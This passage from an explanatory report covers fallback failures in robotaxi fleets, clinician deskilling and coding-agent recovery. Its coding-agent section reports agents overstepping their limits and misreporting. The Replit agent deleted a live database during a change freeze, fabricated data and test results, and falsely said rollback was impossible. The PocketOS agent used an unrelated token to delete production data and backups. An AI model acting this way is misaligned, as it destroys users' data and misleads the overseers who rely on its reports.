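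Nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). More than two hours after the suspension, Lurie was still asking whether the cars were off the roads. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

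### How many cars stalled

SFCTA's account also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, which can't be a count of individual cars because the fleet was smaller than that. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, and Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* gives more than 800 for the whole Bay Area.

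According to the filing, 829 cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 23:00 and logged 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about 1.9 each. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. A car that waited three minutes for help at each of four junctions would count four times.

Waymo adds that some of these stops came from ordinary congestion, and that it can't tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. But the count leaves out waits of under two minutes and gives a two-minute stop the same weight as an hour-long one. It is therefore a poor measure of the depth and duration of the disruption, which the performance curve requires.

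More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest with someone retrieving it. This agrees with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, since 63 is just under 4% of the 1,593 stoppages. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give these numbers at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released them three weeks later.

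### Waymo's explanation and the March hearing

Waymo says it designed the confirmation requests for its small early fleet and hadn't adjusted them as the fleet grew. The requests had worked in smaller outages. In the first days, some outside experts suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile phone coverage and cut the cars off from staff. Waymo's account, which is based on its own records, describes an overloaded queue and no lost connection.

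Waymo has made two main changes, neither of which adds remote assistants. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send the assistants fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, which gives managers more time to act.

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, testified that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. So the hotline, a second human fallback, had run out of capacity at the same time as the first.

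Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Its representatives said they hadn't stopped the service immediately because their protocol is to get riders to their destinations. They declined to say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic, when capacity would grow, or how many cars it had per remote operator. The hearing established that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* puts its total fleet at over 2,500. That makes about 36 cars per assistant if all 70 work at once, and more if they work in shifts.

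Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he attributes it to operational management, because the company had to help too many cars at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, pointed out that California loses power all the time. She wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

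Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no issue that needed a new rule, since its cars had recognised most dark signals and it had already found improvements. But the cars' success with most signals supports the critics. If the driving software mostly worked and the staffing behind it was inadequate, a permit based on how well a single car drives doesn't cover what went wrong.

Later events also make Waymo's position harder to defend. On 4 July 2026 its cars got stuck in holiday traffic, and some idled until their batteries ran out and then blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused the service again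 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event was a blackout, so neither shows that the blackout fix failed. In Woods's terms, that fix made the fleet more robust to one disturbance that its designers now foresee.

### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

A similar stoppage happened in China three months after the blackout. At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.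 Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported people stuck for nearly two hours.

The cause of the Baidu stoppage is uncertain. In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* noted that Baidu had yet to comment on it. A Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the event, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety strategy of stopping on the spot, but it cites no official finding. If it is right, Baidu's cars stopped because they had lost their connection, whereas Waymo's cars could still reach the staff, who were too busy.

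Passengers in Wuhan also had trouble reaching a person. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger said that he pressed the emergency button repeatedly but the system hung up each time, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. The article also reports that Apollo Go was running again in three Wuhan districts on 3 August. Baidu's service took four months to return, while Waymo's was back within about a day.

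Regulation accounted for part of that time. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars and that local authorities were investigating the Wuhan stoppage. Permits resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to cope by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

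### When stopping is safe

Both fleets stopped when in doubt, as their designers intended. This is a form of graceful degradation, and its last step for a driverless car is the *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes such a stop as mandatory in Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under defined conditions without a person ready to take over.

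A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane, by pulling out of the traffic or by driving back to a depot. These are very different outcomes for everybody else on the road. (A Waymo car waiting for a reply isn't formally in a minimal risk condition, because it may yet continue the trip. To the fire engine behind it, that makes no difference.)

One car stopping in its lane is usually acceptable, because other drivers can go around it and a crew can fetch it if necessary. But this depends on stopped cars being rare, room to pass, and a free crew. None of these conditions holds when a single event stops many cars at once, which is a common-cause failure. Suppose a company has six crews and each needs 40 minutes per car. They can fetch nine cars an hour, which is plenty for an ordinary day, but 63 cars would take them seven hours.

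Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult with a system that treats every car as independent.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a general method for deciding when a simple controller should take over from a complex one. A system that uses it has three parts: an advanced controller, often a neural network, that nobody can fully verify; a simple backup controller that engineers can verify; and a monitor that switches between them.

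The important part is the switching condition. Let $R$ be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the backup can keep the system safe. Every $\Delta$ seconds, the monitor takes the current state $x$ and the advanced controller's proposed command $u$, and calculates every state that the system could pass through before the next check. It allows the command only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\Delta}(x, u) \subseteq R$$

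Otherwise the backup takes over at once. For a car moving towards an obstacle at speed $v$, with a braking deceleration of $a$ and a distance $d$ to go, the condition becomes

$$d > v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

as long as the car doesn't speed up before the next check. At 10 metres a second, with half a second between checks and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the backup has to take over when the obstacle is 17.5 metres away. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 12 metres away, the car can't stop in time, however good the backup is. The monitor has to act while everything still looks fine.

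With this design, engineers don't need to prove anything about the neural network, but the proof covers only what is in the state $x$. If the state describes one car and its surroundings, the monitor can stop each of 800 cars safely and still jam a city. The fallback in San Francisco also included people, and no proof can guarantee that a person will reply in time. A monitor for the whole fleet would have to include the length of the queue in its state.

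### A queue for remote help

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 30 in total. A fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 10 requests a minute, which keeps the staff busy a third of the time.

Then the power fails. Each car meets a dark signal every three minutes and sends a request at one in ten of them. Leaving aside ordinary requests for now, that is one request per car every 30 minutes, or 33 a minute from the whole fleet. Demand is only about a tenth higher than capacity, but the backlog grows by about 200 requests an hour.

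It doesn't grow at that rate forever, because a waiting car meets no new signals. With $B$ cars waiting and time in minutes,

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{1000 - B}{30} - 30$$

The backlog reaches about 86 cars after an hour and levels off at 100, when each car waits 3.3 minutes for a reply. As this is longer than 120 seconds, practically every request would then count as a stoppage event under California's definition, at a rate of 1,800 an hour. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

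| Change to the example | Requests handled per minute | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| Ordinary requests continue too | 30 | about 310 | about 10 minutes |
| Each request takes 40 seconds instead of 30 | 22.5 | 325 | about 14 minutes |
| Ten staff instead of fifteen | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 200 cars leave the road | 30 | no lasting backlog | short |
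| Cars send a request at one dark signal in twenty | 30 | no lasting backlog | short |

Managers should worry about the row with ten staff. On an ordinary day, ten people would be busy only half the time, so a company could cut a third of its staff and see no effect until a blackout. Woods's advice to monitor saturation applies here, but managers should track how saturated the staff would be on a bad day.

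The model doesn't account for stopped cars holding up other cars, which makes matters worse because those cars may then send requests of their own. It also isn't a reconstruction of Waymo's queue. The model's cars would cross 20,000 dark signals an hour, while Waymo's crossed about 7,000 in the whole day. For Waymo's queue to overflow, its cars must have sent requests at a much larger share of signals than in the model, or each request must have taken much longer, or fewer staff must have been available. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which.

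The last two rows show ways to cut demand. Taking cars off the road is *load shedding*, which means deliberately dropping some demand so that the system can serve the rest. Grid operators do this when they cut power to some districts to save the whole network. A robotaxi company can refuse new bookings, keep cars out of the affected area and park the empty ones. Sending fewer requests, as Waymo's new blackout setting does, keeps the service running but relies more on the software's decisions at each junction.

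Load shedding takes time, so the switching condition matters again. In the first version of the example, the wait for a reply reaches two minutes when 60 cars are waiting, about 27 minutes after the power fails. If load shedding through bookings and parking takes 20 minutes to have an effect, the company has to start by about the seventh minute. At that point only about 22 cars are waiting and each gets a reply in under 45 seconds, which wouldn't alarm a manager. Waymo's new alert is a sensible answer because it is triggered by a sudden rise in requests, before long delays appear.

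### Checking a human fallback from outside

An organisation that depends on someone else's AI can do a simpler version of this calculation. It needs at least as many staff as the number of requests per minute in the worst hour multiplied by the minutes each request takes. The insurer's claims sorter from earlier might receive 1,000 claims an hour and pass 5% of them to clerks. At six minutes a claim, that work occupies five clerks. If the sorter fails and the insurer still wants to handle every claim, it needs 100 clerks. Hardly any company will keep 95 spare clerks, so the insurer has to decide beforehand which claims can wait.

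San Francisco couldn't require Waymo to share the numbers, because the state regulates robotaxis and the city has no contract with the company for their use. A drill would reveal some of them. Koopman suggested that Waymo run mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, had proposed in a paper that regulators require companies to take part in emergency simulations. Bank regulators in the UK and EU also look at tests of fallbacks. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) adds that a fallback has to work under real pressure, when time is short and the best person to help may be busy elsewhere. A drill held on a quiet day with extra staff doesn't test the fallback under those conditions.

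### Fallback staff who are out of practice

So far there have been too few staff, but each has been able to do the job. Staff may lose that ability if AI normally does the job for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. When the AI is unavailable, the fallback is the doctor working alone.

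*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill explained the whole drop, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examinations than before.

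Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to comments by the researchers in The Hospitalist. The researchers found the decline at several centres and among most of the doctors, and it was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled people can be affected. Chance would also produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

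The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

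A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
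|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69, below that interval, although the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the inexperienced group, because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

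The two studies (Yuichi Mori worked on both) can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working entirely without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after the introduction of AI, but that study ran for three years, so the doctors may have improved for other reasons.

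Even a temporary loss of skill would matter when doctors are the fallback, because an AI outage doesn't give them several months to get back into practice. From the first morning, they would be working without AI after getting used to it, like the doctors in the Polish study. Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks for less experienced workers to show whether AI is hiding a loss of skill. Experienced staff should do them too, but a single hospital will struggle to measure the loss. By the sample-size formula used above for canary sets, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period, more than the Polish study had in either period from its four centres combined. A hospital would do better to schedule regular sessions without AI as a precaution and pool its results with other hospitals.

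## Coding agents that deleted live data, and experiments on recovery from faults

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and change databases as well as answer questions. This makes recovery harder. When Claude gave worse answers in 2025, going back to the earlier software ended the fault. But if an agent deletes a company's records, fixing the agent or switching it off doesn't restore them.

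### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and the agent also produced fake data and test results.

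The freeze failed because it relied on the model following instructions, and the platform carried out the delete command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, according to SFist (2025). Real users depend on a production database, so developers normally test changes on a separate copy, but that safeguard was missing here.

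The agent then delayed recovery by falsely telling Lemkin that the data was gone for good and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, as the engineer Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) and also reverses database changes. Recovery was possible because Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit, including the database, as the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* notes. An agent's statement about backups is generated text and may be wrong unless the agent has queried the backup system. The same caution applies to the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked".

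Masad offered a refund and announced separate databases for development and production, along with better rollback. Separating the databases addresses the cause, but rollback still discards everything since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so users lose more the longer the damage goes unnoticed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database. (Several reports say "Friday 25 April", but the 25th was a Saturday.) Most of the details come from a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

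The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it didn't ask for help but tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. A post on bubbles.town explains that the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. Railway required no confirmation and kept each volume's backups inside the same volume, so a single request deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds.

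PocketOS already had the kind of separate environment that Replit promised after Lemkin's loss, but it didn't help because the token worked in both environments. The missing safeguards were a token limited to its purpose and a recent backup that couldn't be accessed with that token. Crane blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). His criticism of Railway's design is reasonable, but PocketOS had left the token in a file the agent could access.

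Recovery was slow. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis in which rental companies rebuilt months of booking records by hand, which suggests that PocketOS's last backup outside the volume was months old. Railway then helped recover data and improved its safeguards. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) claims that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion. ChatAI is a weak source, but if it is right, PocketOS spent most of those 30 hours without help from the one company that could provide it. A buyer should find out in advance how long its host keeps deleted data and whom to call outside business hours.

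Coding agents have caused other safety failures besides these two. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, cites Al Hasan and Biswas, who counted 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup, the kind of work PocketOS's agent was doing. The count can't show how often agents fail, because people don't file reports about tasks that went well.

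### Which actions can be undone

Engineers can plan recovery only if they know which of an agent's actions are reversible. Some have an exact undo. Others have only a compensating action, which makes up for the original without erasing it, and a few have neither.

| Action | Possible repair | Sensible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a program | Exact undo | Version control or a checkpoint |
| Deleting a customer's record | Exact undo, if the system delays the deletion | A waiting period before the data is erased |
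| Charging a card | Compensation by refund | A spending limit and a record of each charge |
| Sending an email | A correction, which the reader may never open | A person's approval |
| Erasing the only backup | None | No permission to do it |

A saga is a standard way to organise compensating actions. If a process fails halfway, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes. Suppose an agent reserves a rental car, charges the customer and then can't issue the contract. The saga refunds the payment and then cancels the reservation. The customer still sees the charge and the refund on the card statement, and the rental company may have turned somebody else away while the car was reserved.

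Delayed deletion moves an action from the bottom of the table towards the top. The system hides the data at once but erases it only after, say, seven days. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a set of agents that repair cloud systems. The software allows an action only if it has a matching undo. It refuses destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when an agent tries to delete it. The waiting period has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can empty the recycle bin can erase the data immediately.

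*MatOS* (2026) notes that LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, saves checkpoints of an agent's progress. These let an interrupted agent pick up where it left off, but they don't restore a database that the agent changed. Lemkin's rollback worked because Replit's checkpoints included the database.

### Recovery with hourly snapshots

Suppose a rental company takes 60 bookings an hour, day and night, and copies its database at the start of every hour. An agent deletes the database at 14:50. Staff notice at 15:20 and need 40 minutes to restore it, so service returns at 16:00. The recovery time is 70 minutes, 30 of which passed before anyone noticed.

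The recovery point is 14:00, so the company loses the 50 bookings it took between 14:00 and 14:50. A script that automatically restores the latest snapshot would recover no data, because that snapshot, from 15:00, is a copy of an empty database.

The recovery point depends heavily on where the company keeps its copies:

| Arrangement | Recovery point | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | 14:50 | 0 |
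| Hourly snapshots plus a log of every change, both stored separately | 14:49 | about 1 |
| Hourly snapshots, stored separately | 14:00 | 50 |
| Hourly snapshots in the deleted volume, nightly copy elsewhere at 02:00 | 02:00 | 770 |
| Hourly snapshots in the deleted volume, last outside copy 30 days old | 30 days earlier | 43,200 |

PocketOS was probably closest to the last row. More frequent snapshots would not have helped, because the same request would have deleted them too. The outside copy needs different credentials. A common arrangement lets the production system add backups but not change or delete old ones, which also helps if an intruder steals the agent's token.

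Damage that goes unnoticed is worse than deletion. If the agent instead puts wrong return dates on existing bookings at 14:50 and nobody notices until 17:20, restoring the 14:00 snapshot also discards 200 bookings taken since then, unless staff copy the good ones across. If the company keeps only the latest 24 snapshots, it loses the last clean one at 14:00 the next day.

### Retrying without doing the work twice

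Agents also damage data when they try to recover from ordinary faults. Suppose an agent asks a payment system to refund £40 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the customer may get £80, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. Many agent toolkits include automatic retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times. If every refund goes through but every reply is lost, the customer receives four refunds, totalling £160.

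The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to a request and reuses each time it resends that request. The payment system records the keys it has already handled and ignores repeats. This works only if the payment system supports idempotency keys.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, showed that idempotency keys alone don't solve the problem. The experiment replayed 96 stored model responses so that every version of the software faced the same requests, and injected crashes, lost replies and other faults at chosen moments. A separate record in the target system showed what had actually happened. The experiment included 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

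The full design combined keys with a ledger, which records each action before and after it runs, and reconciliation, which checks with the target system after a crash. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full design never repeated an action, while each of the three simpler designs did so 117 times. Xu then removed parts of the full design:

- Without the ledger and the functions tied to it, actions still didn't repeat. But in all 170 trials that tested for it, an action had taken place with no record of its completion, and successful recoveries fell from 300 out of 300 to 200.
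- Without reconciliation, all 100 crashes that came just after an action left its outcome unknown.

In the refund example, the key prevents a double payment, but someone still has to find out whether the first one happened.

The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The trials used stored responses, so this figure leaves out the time a real agent spends waiting for its model, and users would notice a smaller slowdown. The safeguards also caused failures. The software marked an action as complete only if it had written evidence, so when Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. The study is a preprint by one person, who used one machine at a time and a target system built for the study.

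### Undoing a failed repair before trying again

STRATUS tests a different kind of retry, in which the agent's first plan fails and it tries another. Its agents group up to 20 commands into a transaction, a set of changes that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole. Before and after each transaction, the software calculates how bad the system's condition is:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

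Here $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service guarantees and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, with a weight for each. If the score $\mu$ has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the software undoes them in reverse order and the agent tries another plan. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the change stays. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so the software undoes the change and the score returns to 15.

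Chen and colleagues ran three versions on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark with simulated cloud failures. All three used GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| No retry | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

The benchmark's own agent, also on GPT-4o, solved six. Retrying without undo took longer than the full version and solved only one more problem than giving up after the first attempt. This is probably because a failed repair leaves the system even harder to fix. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between nine and three is large.

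Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9% for the benchmark's agent. But in eight problems, restarting the failed components removed the injected fault, whereas a wrong setting in a real system would usually remain after a restart.

The severity score $\mu$ also doesn't count damage that sets off no alerts. Deleting an idle backup, for example, wouldn't change $\mu$, so the transaction would stand. STRATUS relies on its other rule, that every action must have an undo, to prevent this. Its safety proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues concede is difficult once an action reaches outside systems. Customers may also suffer while the score is at 22, even if it ends at 11.

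### Why recovery matters more in long tasks

If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance that all $n$ steps end well is

$$P = \bigl[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n$$

If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success and the agent repairs no errors, $P = 0.98^{20} = 0.67$. If the agent repairs four errors in five, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and $P = 0.996^{20} = 0.92$. To get the same result without repair, the agent would have to make a fifth as many errors. That reduction may take a while, since *MatOS* cites research by Rabanser and colleagues in which recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

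The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, but real errors often share a cause. If an expired password ruined every step in a few runs and none in the others, more than 67% of tasks would succeed at the same average error rate. Long tasks can also get harder as they go on. If steps succeed 98% of the time in the first half and 95% in the second, only 49% of tasks succeed without repair, and 87% with it. The chance of repair may vary too, since an agent that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when checking its work.

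The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A company that runs 1,000 of these tasks a week should expect about 400 errors. If one error in a hundred destroys something for good, the company will have about four permanent losses a week, even if the agent repairs most of the other errors and 92% of tasks succeed.

### Can agents catch four errors in five?

One experiment came close to that figure but measured something easier. In *ReliabilityBench*, Aayush Gupta (2026) gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, and injected faults into their tools. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while agents that also wrote a critique of their own failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). A gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence that self-criticism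 hurts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also finds that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable, and bases its recovery method on what the tools returned.

The 81% is a share of faults. If a task meets two faults and the agent has an 81% chance of recovering from each, it gets through both only 65% of the time. All 47 faults come with an explicit error message, such as a timeout or a rate limit (a refusal because of too many requests), so they exclude incomplete or outdated data, which an agent may not notice. When the benchmark simulates a recoverable fault, it returns an error without running the tool, so trying again can never cause a double booking. The test therefore omits the lost replies that Xu studied.

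*ReliabilityBench* also ranks rate limits as the most harmful fault. Under rate limits, 93.75% of runs succeeded, compared with 96.25% under mixed faults. Each fault type had 80 runs, so the difference is two runs.

Another approach is to have agents check each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six teams of agents on coding, maths, translation and text evaluation. They made one member of each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a lead agent compares the work of others; 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other; and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. Only two teams had each structure, so other differences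 between the teams may explain part of the ranking.

The researchers then added an inspector agent to a linear coding team and told the other agents to challenge the work they received. The team scored 76.2 with no faulty member, 43.3 with one and 75.0 after these changes. It regained 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost, or 96.4%. That figure is a share of lost performance, not of errors as the paper's abstract describes it, so it can't replace the four in five in the formula.

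Huang and colleagues also found that agents in all six teams could accept a faulty program if it contained a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Lemkin faced a similar problem when the agent told him rollback was impossible. In both cases, the remedy is to check the system itself.

### What counts as a recovery

The share of tasks with successful self-recovery, meaning those that met a fault and still ended correctly without human help, depends on how "correctly" is defined. Sachin Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, ran agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and checked the files and records they left behind. When GPT-4.1 received a neutral reminder to continue, it reached the correct final state in 134 of 202 runs (66%). It met the full requirements, which included reading the source files and verifying the result, in only 67 of 200 (34%).

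The score also counts some good decisions as failures. In one of the six test conditions, the agent loses its permission halfway through and can't finish. The run counts as unsuccessful even if the agent stops and reports the problem, which may be the right thing to do.

The main experiment compared the neutral reminder with specific advice on how to recover. GPT-4o mini did worse with the advice, fully succeeding in 124 of 216 runs, compared with 142 with the reminder. The advice made no clear difference to two other models. In 20 pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the reminder. All 20 involved rate limits, and each time the advised agent stopped using its tools and reported that the task was incomplete. This may be because the advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete". In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, a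 much newer model, did worse with the advice in 17 pairs of runs and better in none.

Ordinary code did better in an earlier experiment, where one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's full successes under rate limits from 21 of 48 to 46. A revised form of advice later helped, with 161 correct final states in 192 runs compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Sachin Gupta therefore concludes that developers should test advice against explicit recovery controls before relying on it. The tasks were closely related and their prompts supplied the exact text to write, so the results may not carry over to more open-ended work.

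A different measure compares accuracy with and without faults. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give it as

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% when faults are injected scores 0.95, while one that stays at 40% scores a perfect 1, so the ratio should be reported with both accuracy figures. The ratio also depends on which faults the tester injects and how often. Neither measure counts harm done during the task, such as a duplicate refund or a false report of success, so testers have to count that separately.

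### Running a fault test

An organisation that builds its own agent can put a small program between the agent and its tools, and have it block or alter selected calls. A buyer can do the same if the agent works through tools that the buyer controls. With a closed product, the buyer can still cause faults on its own side, for example by withdrawing a permission or shutting down a test database in the middle of a task. A practical test has five steps:

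1. Set up a separate account with artificial data and its own credentials. PocketOS's token shows why a staging area within the production account isn't enough.
2. Choose tasks whose correct final state a program can check, and run them without faults to get a baseline.
3. Repeat them with planned faults. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* catches the first call to a chosen tool and then decides whether later calls fail too, which separates brief faults from lasting ones. The plan should include a reply that goes missing after the action has taken place.
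4. Compare the database with the expected result, count duplicated or unrequested changes, and check whether the agent's final report is true.
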